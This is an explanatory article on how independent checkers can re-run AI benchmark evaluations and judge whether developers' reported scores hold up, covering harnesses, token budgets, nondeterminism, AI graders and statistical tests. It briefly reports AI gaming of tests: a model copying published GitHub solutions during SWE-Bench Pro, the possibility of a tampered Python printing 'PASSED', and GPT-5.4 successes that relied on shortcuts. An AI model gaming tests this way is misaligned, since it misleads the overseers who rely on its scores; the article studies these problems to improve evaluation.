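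Memory can matter more than tools. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzle games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (compaction), the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on its semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that kept its reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

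Most published comparisons of harnesses use single runs, so part of each gap may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. No harness was consistently best.

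Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with three models in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third.

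A checker who can't get the developer's harness has no standard correction to apply, because using a different one may change the score by close to zero or by more than ten points, in either direction. The effect also depends on the kind of task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that elaborate harnesses help weaker models most on bug fixing, but can help stronger models more on open-ended work such as writing a whole program. Many dangerous-capability tests are long and open-ended, so the harness may have its largest effect on the tests where a wrong score would do the most harm.

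The environment and the scoring code can shift results as well. When one leading model had internet access during SWE-Bench Pro, it copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task test, so a checker who cuts off internet access could get a much lower score than the developer, even if the developer reported its score accurately.

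The old scoring program also failed some correct solutions because it couldn't install its hidden tests over a file that the agent had edited. This affected 44 runs by two models. It could also pass an agent that hadn't solved anything, because it ran the tests on the agent's own machine, where a tampered copy of Python could print "PASSED". Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and now score each solution on a clean machine. A checker can't use the new version to confirm a score from the old one.

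### How much computing the model may use

An agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens, steps or time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this finding and notes that performance was still rising at the largest budget. On AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

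The gains are much smaller on some other tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more than the usual budget on five tests.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
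| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in coding may have been small partly because the budgets were already generous.

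Allowing extra attempts also raises scores. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted the best one, scores were 6 to 17 points higher than on the first submission. A checker who allows five attempts is therefore running a different test from a developer who allows one.

Time limits are particularly hard to copy. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs used all of it. If the developer's servers are slower on the day of the re-run, the model gets less done in the same time.

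Fixed token budgets understate what newer models can do the most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. A developer that keeps the same budget from one model to the next, perhaps for consistency, may therefore understate each new model by more than the last.

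### Two re-runs that answer different questions

A faithful re-run copies the developer's setup to check whether it produces the reported number. A strong-elicitation re-run gives the model the best tools and budget that a capable user might plausibly have, to check whether the developer's setup understated what the model can do.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model solves 50% of a set of network-attack tasks. The developer reports a score of 30% with a stated budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. A checker repeats the test with the same budget, gets 31% and confirms the result. But if each doubling of the budget adds six percentage points, the model would score about 56% with 50 million tokens per task. Repeating the faithful re-run ten times would only make the 30% more certain, because every repeat would use the same limited budget that keeps the score low.

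Evaluators can have good reasons to set a low token budget. AISI capped some cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the models succeeded so often that it couldn't estimate the longest task they could manage. It says that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do.

The 56% is also consistent with the developer's 30% if the developer claimed only that the model scored 30% with 2.5 million tokens. But it would undermine a claim that the model can't carry out such attacks. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget.

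Elicitation can be too strong, since almost any model might cross a threshold if the checker spent enough. OpenAI suggests matching the budget to the attacker the test is meant to represent, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a risk. The checker also needs to read the transcripts, because a model under strong elicitation may find shortcuts instead of doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that relied on shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

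A checker with enough money should do the faithful re-run first and then change one thing at a time. With only the 56% result, the checker couldn't tell whether the gap came from the larger budget or from a false report. If there is money for only one run, a faithful re-run is the better check of an advertised coding score, but strong elicitation is usually more useful for checking a low danger score. If the model still scores well below the threshold with good tools and a large budget, the decision to skip safeguards looks sound even if the developer's own number was slightly off.

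### What a developer has to disclose

For a faithful re-run, the checker needs enough detail to rebuild the setup without guessing. OpenAI's playbook and the template published by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, cover most of the following list:

- the version of the test and the exact tasks, including any that the developer left out
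- the model snapshot, its reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on
- the full text of the system message and the prompt template
- the temperature, the interface and the date of the run
- the harness and its version, the tools, and what happens when the conversation gets too long
- the computer environment, including whether the agent had internet access
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and attempts, and any feedback between attempts
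- the scoring code or grading model, and how it treats refusals, errors and repeated attempts
- the result for each task, the tokens used and the cost

Developers don't have to publish all of this. They could share hazardous prompts or a proprietary harness with a checker in confidence, and publish a hash of each file.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for supposedly the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to believe. They then scored twelve well-known papers, each introducing a benchmark, on how fully they described the test, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for the eight papers on agent tests and 0.66 for the four on older, static tests such as sets of mathematics problems.

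None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact container image (the packaged copy of the computer on which the agent works). Several gave only the image's name, which its owner can later attach to different contents.

The audit is a pilot scored by one person. It covers papers that introduce tests, not the system cards in which developers report their models' results, so developers may disclose more or less than these averages suggest. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they think software that records settings automatically would help more than stricter peer review. That seems right, because an engineer recording forty settings by hand will probably forget a few.

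### What shared tools fix

A checker who uses the same public code as the developer doesn't have to rebuild the test from a description. Inspect Evals is a free collection of more than 70 evaluations that run on AISI's Inspect software. Two parties who use the same version get the same template and scoring code by default. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers test new contributions automatically, read the logs for broken tools, and run part of each test to check that scores come within 5% of the original results.

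The maintainers often find larger differences, because the original authors didn't publish details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint. To limit costs, contributors often check only 10% to 20% of the questions or spend at most $100, so they can miss rare faults. The collection also has no standard way to use private test sets. The maintainers chose not to tune prompts or scaffolds to individual models, which keeps comparisons consistent, but a checker who wants strong elicitation has to add it.

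Shared code doesn't help much if the developer produced its score in an internal harness. It can also spread mistakes, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If the scoring code in a shared evaluation rejects a correct answer, the developer and the checker will both mark it wrong, and their scores will agree.

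## Why the same test gives different scores on different runs

Even with the right snapshot and an exact copy of the harness, the checker will probably get a slightly different score, because the model won't write exactly the same answers twice. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness, and some from the way computers add numbers. Graders and test environments add further variation.

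### How a model picks its words

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Software called the sampler then picks one at random, according to those probabilities. If "Paris" has a probability of 90% and "Lyon" has 10%, the answer will be "Lyon" about one time in ten. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model uses the extended text to calculate the next set of probabilities.

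A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the sampler always picks the most probable token. This happens even when people run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Rounding errors that depend on other people's requests

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits could add 1,000, 4 and 4 in two ways:

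- (1,000 + 4) + 4. The first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4). The first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1.

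A chip's many cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a model uses to write text hardly ever depend on which core finishes first. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical. This is evidence against a common theory that the cores' unpredictable timing made the order of additions vary.

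The order of addition varies because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. To save time, the software splits long sums among the cores differently for small and large batches, and each split adds the numbers in a different order. A checker who sends the same question at noon and at 3 a.m. may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

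Rounding errors usually make no difference, because the most likely token stays the most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can swap their order, and the model then writes the rest of its answer from a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company made the software batch-invariant, meaning that it adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

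A model's answers can change between runs with little effect on its score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The load changed the text of 790 answers but the final result of only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On a test like this, batch effects alone are unlikely to explain a gap of several percentage points.

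### What the fix costs

The first version of the fix, batch-independent computation, was slow. On one chip, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the fix, and 42 seconds after some improvements. On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable output can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request pushed its whole batch onto slower code and cut the server's output by 56%.

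Newer methods cause much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal because it keeps the fast code and holds constant only the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. A company serving millions of customers might still object to a 5% slowdown, but for a single evaluation, even taking twice as long would often be acceptable.

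### How a small difference grows in an agent test

An agent may write thousands of tokens while it works on a task, and one early difference can change which file it opens, what it finds there and what it tries next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to the web framework Django. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

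Runs usually split early. For one model, the median split came at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore delayed the split by a sentence or two, in attempts many pages long.

To measure the effect on scores, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of each combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. At temperature 0 it was between 1.0 and 1.8, and above 1.5 for about half of the combinations.

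Setting the temperature to 0 to remove some of the randomness is a mistake if the developer used a different setting, because it can change the average score. In the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The lower temperature didn't make the score any steadier, as the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both settings.

### Why some scores vary more than others

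If luck on one task doesn't affect luck on another, the size of the variation follows from a short formula:

standard deviation of the score = √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

Here pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, and N is the number of tasks. A task that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 70%, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or one percentage point. About 95% of runs would score between 68% and 72%.

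A model can have uncertain outcomes on many tasks in the same test. In its own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% were solved on some attempts and failed on others.

Stronger models can have much more consistent scores. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer software. The model fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, and all the variation in the score came from the other two. The standard deviation was still 1.79 points, because each task in such a short test is worth two points. High scores leave less room for variation, so the same model's scores might vary more on a harder test.

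The order of models can be more stable than their scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times each. The winner scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but the same agents came first, second and last every time. A re-run may therefore confirm a developer's claim to be ahead of its rivals even if it doesn't reproduce the exact score.

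### Graders that change their minds

Even a single version of a grading model can give the same answer different marks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had two AI graders each mark the same 52 agent-written research papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus was more consistent on individual questions about a paper. But a paper had to satisfy every question in a category to pass it, so one changed answer could change the overall grade.

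How much scores vary between runs also depends on the kind of work being marked. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI marker at temperature 0 gave nearly identical marks to structured physics questions each time, but only about 10% of essays got the same mark on every run. Consistent marks can also be wrong. The marker ranked the essays in a fairly similar order from one run to the next, but that order was almost unrelated to the human markers' order.

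The widest spread comes from LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks in which agents use online tools. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the same model through it 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The grading model wrote new criteria for each task in every run, so it could judge the same work more strictly in one run than in another.

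Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the agent's work as well as the grading, so the 19-point spread isn't due to the grader alone. As a rough check, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points for an average of 69.4% on 95 tasks if chance affects each task independently, and less if some tasks are harder than others. The measured standard deviation was 5.4 points, so something may have raised or lowered scores across entire runs, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

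Graders don't always cause most of the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed automatic checks. Someone verifying a result can separate the grader's variation from the agent's without re-running the agent, by grading one saved set of transcripts several times. Any variation must then come from the grader.

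### Environments that change between runs

Agents depend on websites, search services and computers that may be slow or unavailable. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as wrong if it took more than 120 seconds, so a slow search service could turn a right answer into a failure. The study ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of research and tool use. On the hardest level, about 70% of the variance in results came from differences between attempts at the same question, and the rest came from differences between questions. For GPT-5 with search, differences between attempts accounted for about 37% of the variance.

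Test builders can reduce this kind of variation. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they set new limits on time, memory and processing power after running the tasks with more of each than they needed, and the new version has fewer timeouts and errors. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because some environments fail altogether.

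### Which kinds of chance a checker can remove

Randomness in the sampler is easy to remove without changing the temperature. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of choices. Xin and colleagues combined recorded seeds with batch-independent computation, and all 512 of a model's answers at temperature 1 were identical when they changed the batches.

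| Source of variation | What removes it | With open weights | With a closed commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | A recorded seed | Yes | Only if the provider offers seeds that work |
| Order of additions | Batch-independent computation on the same software and chips | Yes, at some cost in speed | Only the provider can do it |
| AI grader | Fixed criteria and a repeatable grader, or ordinary scoring code | Yes | Yes, if the grader itself has open weights |
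| Environment | A sealed computer, saved web pages and generous time limits | Mostly | Mostly, but the provider's speed still affects timed tasks |

A checker using a closed service has little control over the first two causes. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that most providers either don't let users set a seed or don't keep results repeatable when their infrastructure changes. The checker also can't see the batch size or choose which other requests are in the batch.

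For a closed service, the checker should compare sets of scores instead of single scores. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in its own scaffold ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%. If a developer had published the best of these and a checker had got the worst, their results would have differed by 5.4 points even though neither had done anything wrong. The average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so it is a much better basis for a tolerance. If single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing only the best of ten runs would raise a developer's score by about 2.3 points on average, which is another reason to ask for the logs of every run.

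### When an exact match is a fair demand

Scoring code that doesn't use an AI grader should give exactly the same score every time it processes the same transcripts. A checker can require this for any model, open or closed.

A checker can realistically reproduce a model's answers word for word on question sets if the model is open-weight or the developer lets the checker use its machines. Both runs need the same weights, software, settings, and type and number of chips. For an agent test, the tools also have to return the same results each time, which rules out live websites and even a command that prints the time.

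The developer has to prepare for this before the original run. If it ran the test with ordinary software on a busy server, nobody can recreate the batches afterwards. For a safety result close to a threshold, the preparation seems worth the extra computing.

An exact match is strong evidence that the developer's transcripts came from the model and settings it named. But a developer could try ten seeds and submit only the highest-scoring run, which would still match exactly. The checker should therefore also run the test several times with new seeds.

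## Deciding whether a re-run agrees with the reported score

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 70% of 500 coding tasks, and a checker runs the same snapshot in the same harness and gets 67%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, or the reported score could be wrong. To decide, the checker needs to know how much the score varies between runs, how many runs each party made, and how large a misstatement would matter.

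### What a standard error includes

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. For a test with right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

A score of 75.8% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3.0 points. About 95% of the time, the score should fall within 1.96 standard errors, or six points, of the true value. Readers should check what a developer's error bars mean, because according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the bars nearly always show one standard error, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

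Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The variance of the score (the square of its standard error) then has two parts:

variance of the score = (variance in difficulty between questions + average variance between attempts at the same question) / number of questions

Take the earlier example of a model that averages 70% on 500 tasks, 100 of which it solves half the time. Its score has a standard error of 2.05 points. The choice of questions contributes 1.8 points and run-to-run variation contributes 1.0. (Their squares add up, not the figures themselves.)

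A buyer who wants to know how well the model codes in general should count both run-to-run variation and variation from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises benchmark builders who count only the first, because most people care about the underlying ability and not about one list of questions. A checker only needs to know whether this model gets this score on these 500 tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, they raise the developer's and the checker's scores equally and don't affect the difference, so the checker needs to count only run-to-run variation.

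With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point, 95% of the differences between two honest runs fall within 2.8 points. A checker who used the full standard error for both scores would accept any difference within 5.7 points, and so would accept the 67%.

Repeating the test also helps a checker more than it helps someone comparing two models. In one of Miller's examples, two models take a 198-question test. Answering every question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference between two sets of runs by a single model would fall from 11.5 points to 3.6.

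### Comparing results task by task

If the developer shares its result for each task, the checker can see which outcomes differ between the two runs. In the 70% and 67% example, suppose the developer's run solved 30 tasks that the checker's run failed, and the checker's run solved 15 that the developer's failed. If both runs came from the same model and setup, each of these 45 differences was equally likely to favor either run. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

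The list of changed tasks may also suggest a cause. If most of the 30 lost tasks come from one software project, the checker's copy of that project may be broken.

Comparing results task by task can also reveal differences that the totals don't show. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. In 145 of them, the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, they got different questions right. Matching totals therefore don't prove that the same model produced both scores. Repeated runs of one model normally differ on some tasks too, so the checker has to compare the number of changed tasks with that normal variation.

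### How far apart two honest results can be

Call the run-to-run standard deviation s. A single reported score varies by s around the model's average, and the mean of m re-runs varies by s/√m around the same average. The variances add, so the difference between the reported score and the re-run mean has a standard deviation of

s × √(1 + 1/m)

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between an honestly reported score and a re-run. NIST's *Prediction Limits* gives a more general formula, which replaces the 1 with 1/n when the developer reports the average of n runs.

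Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and the median s was 1.5 points. At that value, the interval is ±4.2 points with one re-run, ±3.2 with five and ±3.1 with ten. More re-runs cannot bring it below ±2.9 points, because they don't reduce the noise in the developer's single run. Only the developer can reduce that noise, by averaging several runs of its own.

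The checker has to measure s for each test. For Vaghasiya and colleagues' 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, s was 5.4 points, so two honestly reported runs could differ by 15 points. A fixed tolerance doesn't account for how much s varies between tests. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results, by default accepts anything within 5% of the original value. For a LiveMCPBench score of 69.4%, that is 3.5 points, and two honestly reported runs would differ by more than that about 65% of the time.

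A few whole-run scores give a poor estimate of s. If the checker estimates s from two re-runs and gets 1.5 points, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 12.7 and the interval widens to ±23 points. With five re-runs and the same estimate, the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval is ±4.6 points. Results for each question give a much better estimate. In a simulation that Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, using per-question results made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. With these results, even two runs can be enough. If 45 of 500 tasks change outcome between the two runs, the estimate of s is √(45/2)/500, or 0.95 points.

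Underestimating s leads to false accusations. If the true s were twice the checker's estimate, about a third of honest results would fall outside the 95% interval. This mistake may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. As a safeguard, the paper describes comparing two samples from the same model to see whether the method wrongly finds a difference. A checker with ten re-runs could do the same with two groups of five.

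The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues' scores were consistent with a bell curve in 11 of the 12 combinations, but ten runs per combination are too few to detect a moderate departure. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars are unreliable when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

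*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) used a prediction interval to check results from 36 machine learning papers. Five people independently re-ran each experiment, and the published score counted as a match if it fell within the interval around their five scores or within 1% of their average. Of the 1,212 results that people managed to re-run, 183 (15%) did not match. Chance alone should put only about 5% outside the interval, so many of the mismatches probably have another cause. However, results from one paper often share code, so a few bugs could account for a lot of the mismatches.

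### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A reported score inside the prediction interval isn't significantly different from the re-run, but this is weak evidence that the score is accurate if the interval is wide. If a developer adds three points to its score and the checker re-runs the test once, the inflated score will still fall inside the ±4.2-point interval 71% of the time. A checker who ran fewer tasks would have a wider interval and would miss even larger exaggerations.

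Epoch AI used this kind of test to compare eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own. A reported score would have failed only if it differed from Epoch AI's by roughly four to six points or more.

Most of Singh's comparisons were inconclusive. Among newer models, 6% showed a detectable difference, 17% had enough evidence to show that the two models were within two points of each other, and 78% showed neither. Developers who describe a compressed model as equivalent to the original rarely acknowledge that their results may be inconclusive. Singh audited 16 such claims and found that none of the developers had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

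### Testing for agreement

To show agreement, the checker has to rule out a misstatement large enough to matter. The standard method is an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests:

1. Before running anything, the checker sets a margin, using the materiality threshold for that result.
2. One test asks whether the data rule out a reported score that is too high by the margin or more.
3. The other asks whether they rule out a score that is too low by the margin or more.
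4. The checker concludes that the results agree only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

A quicker way to do the same calculation is to draw a 90% interval around the observed gap and check that it lies entirely within the margin. Suppose the margin is five points, s is 1.5, and the reported score is two points above the average of five re-runs. The interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the results agree. If the same gap came from a single re-run, the interval would run from −1.5 to 5.5 points, and the checker couldn't conclude that the results agree.

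The checker has to set the margin for agreement before seeing the re-run's score, because afterwards they could always find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each of its comparisons could have passed, but treats these figures only as bounds on how large an effect could be. It recommends calling a result inconclusive when the bound is wider than any defensible margin.

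### False accusations and missed misstatements

A checker can err by accusing an honest developer or by missing a misstatement. By chance, 5% of accurate results will fall outside a 95% prediction interval, however many re-runs the checker does. Extra re-runs do raise the detection probability, which is the chance of exposing a misstatement in a result the checker has picked. The table shows this probability when s is 1.5 and the developer ran the test once.

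| Re-runs | Score wrong by 2 points | Wrong by 3 points | Wrong by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% | 65% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 27% | 52% | 92% |

Going from one re-run to five helps a lot, but another five add hardly any benefit. To detect small misstatements, the checker also needs the developer to have done more runs. The next table assumes that both parties average their scores over the same number of runs. It gives the number each needs for an 80% chance of detecting a misstatement as large as the margin, and for an 80% chance of confirming agreement when there is no misstatement.

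| Margin | Runs each to detect a misstatement | Runs each to confirm agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 39 |
| 2 points | 9 | 10 |
| 3 points | 4 | 5 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2 |

If the developer ran the test only once, no number of re-runs can confirm that the scores agree within two points. With a margin of five points, four re-runs are enough for an 80% chance of confirming agreement.

A checker who tests many results is likely to make a false accusation. If 20 results are all accurate, the chance that at least one falls outside its 95% interval is 64%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for AI evaluations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on one leaderboard were not significant after a correction for this problem. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 20 and flag a result only if chance would produce so large a gap no more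 than 0.25% of the time. With five re-runs, this correction widens the interval from ±3.2 to ±5.0 points and reduces the chance of catching a five-point misstatement from 86% to 51%.

Instead, the checker could keep the narrower interval and investigate every result outside it before accusing anyone. More re-runs won't always clear an honest developer. If its reported run was unusually lucky, re-runs will keep coming out lower, and the checker will become more certain of a gap that arose by chance. The developer's other runs, if it did any, are better evidence.

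When a result supports a safety decision, the checker can compare the re-runs directly with the threshold, which avoids the noise in the developer's reported score. Say a developer must add safeguards if its model averages 50% or more on a dangerous-capability test, and it reports 48% from one run. Ten re-runs average 51%, with a 95% range of 50.1% to 51.9%. The three-point gap is just inside the prediction interval, so the 48% may be an honest result that came out low by chance. The model still crosses the threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards.

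### Re-running only some of the tasks

A checker who repeats only some tasks should compare their results with the developer's results on the same tasks. Suppose a checker repeats a random 100 tasks once each with the earlier model, for which 100 of the 500 tasks are uncertain. If the developer reported honestly and shared its result for each task, the two scores will differ by no more than 6.2 points 95% of the time. If the developer shared only its total score, that limit rises to 8.5 points, because the sample may be easier or harder than the full test.

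The range may be even wider if the tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

A checker with enough money for 500 attempts does better to try all 500 tasks once than to try 100 tasks five times each. Trying every task once gives a range of ±2.8 points, compared with ±4.8 for the repeated sample. Repetition makes the checker's own results on the 100 tasks more precise, but the developer still has only one attempt at each.

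To look for invented successes, a checker might re-run only the tasks that the developer says its model solved. The model will fail some of these even if the developer was honest. In the example, the model typically solves 350 tasks in a run, the 300 certain ones and about 50 of the uncertain ones. In a second run it would solve about half of those 50 again, so it would pass about 325 of the 350, or 93%. A checker who expected 100% would find the other 25 or so results suspicious.

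### Stopping early

Re-runs are expensive, so a checker may want to look at the scores as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. But using an ordinary test after every run makes false alarms more common. If the checker tests the running average at the 5% level after each of five runs, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One version uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the results are if the reported score is five points too high than if it is accurate:

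likelihood ratio = exp(5 × (gap − 2.5) / (s² × (1 + 1/m)))

Here the gap is the reported score minus the average of the re-runs so far. If the reported score is accurate, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the checker looks. If the score really is five points too high, the chance that the ratio ever falls to 1/20 is also at most 5%. The checker can therefore stop when it reaches either value. With s at 1.5 and one reported run, the stopping points are:

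| Re-runs so far | Stop and report a discrepancy if the gap is at least | Stop and rule out a 5-point overstatement if the gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 1.2 |

If the average gap settles at 2.5 points, the test will never produce a result, so the checker should also set a maximum number of runs. To also rule out an understatement, the checker calculates a second ratio for a score five points too low. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) combines the evidence from the two sides by counting only the weaker.

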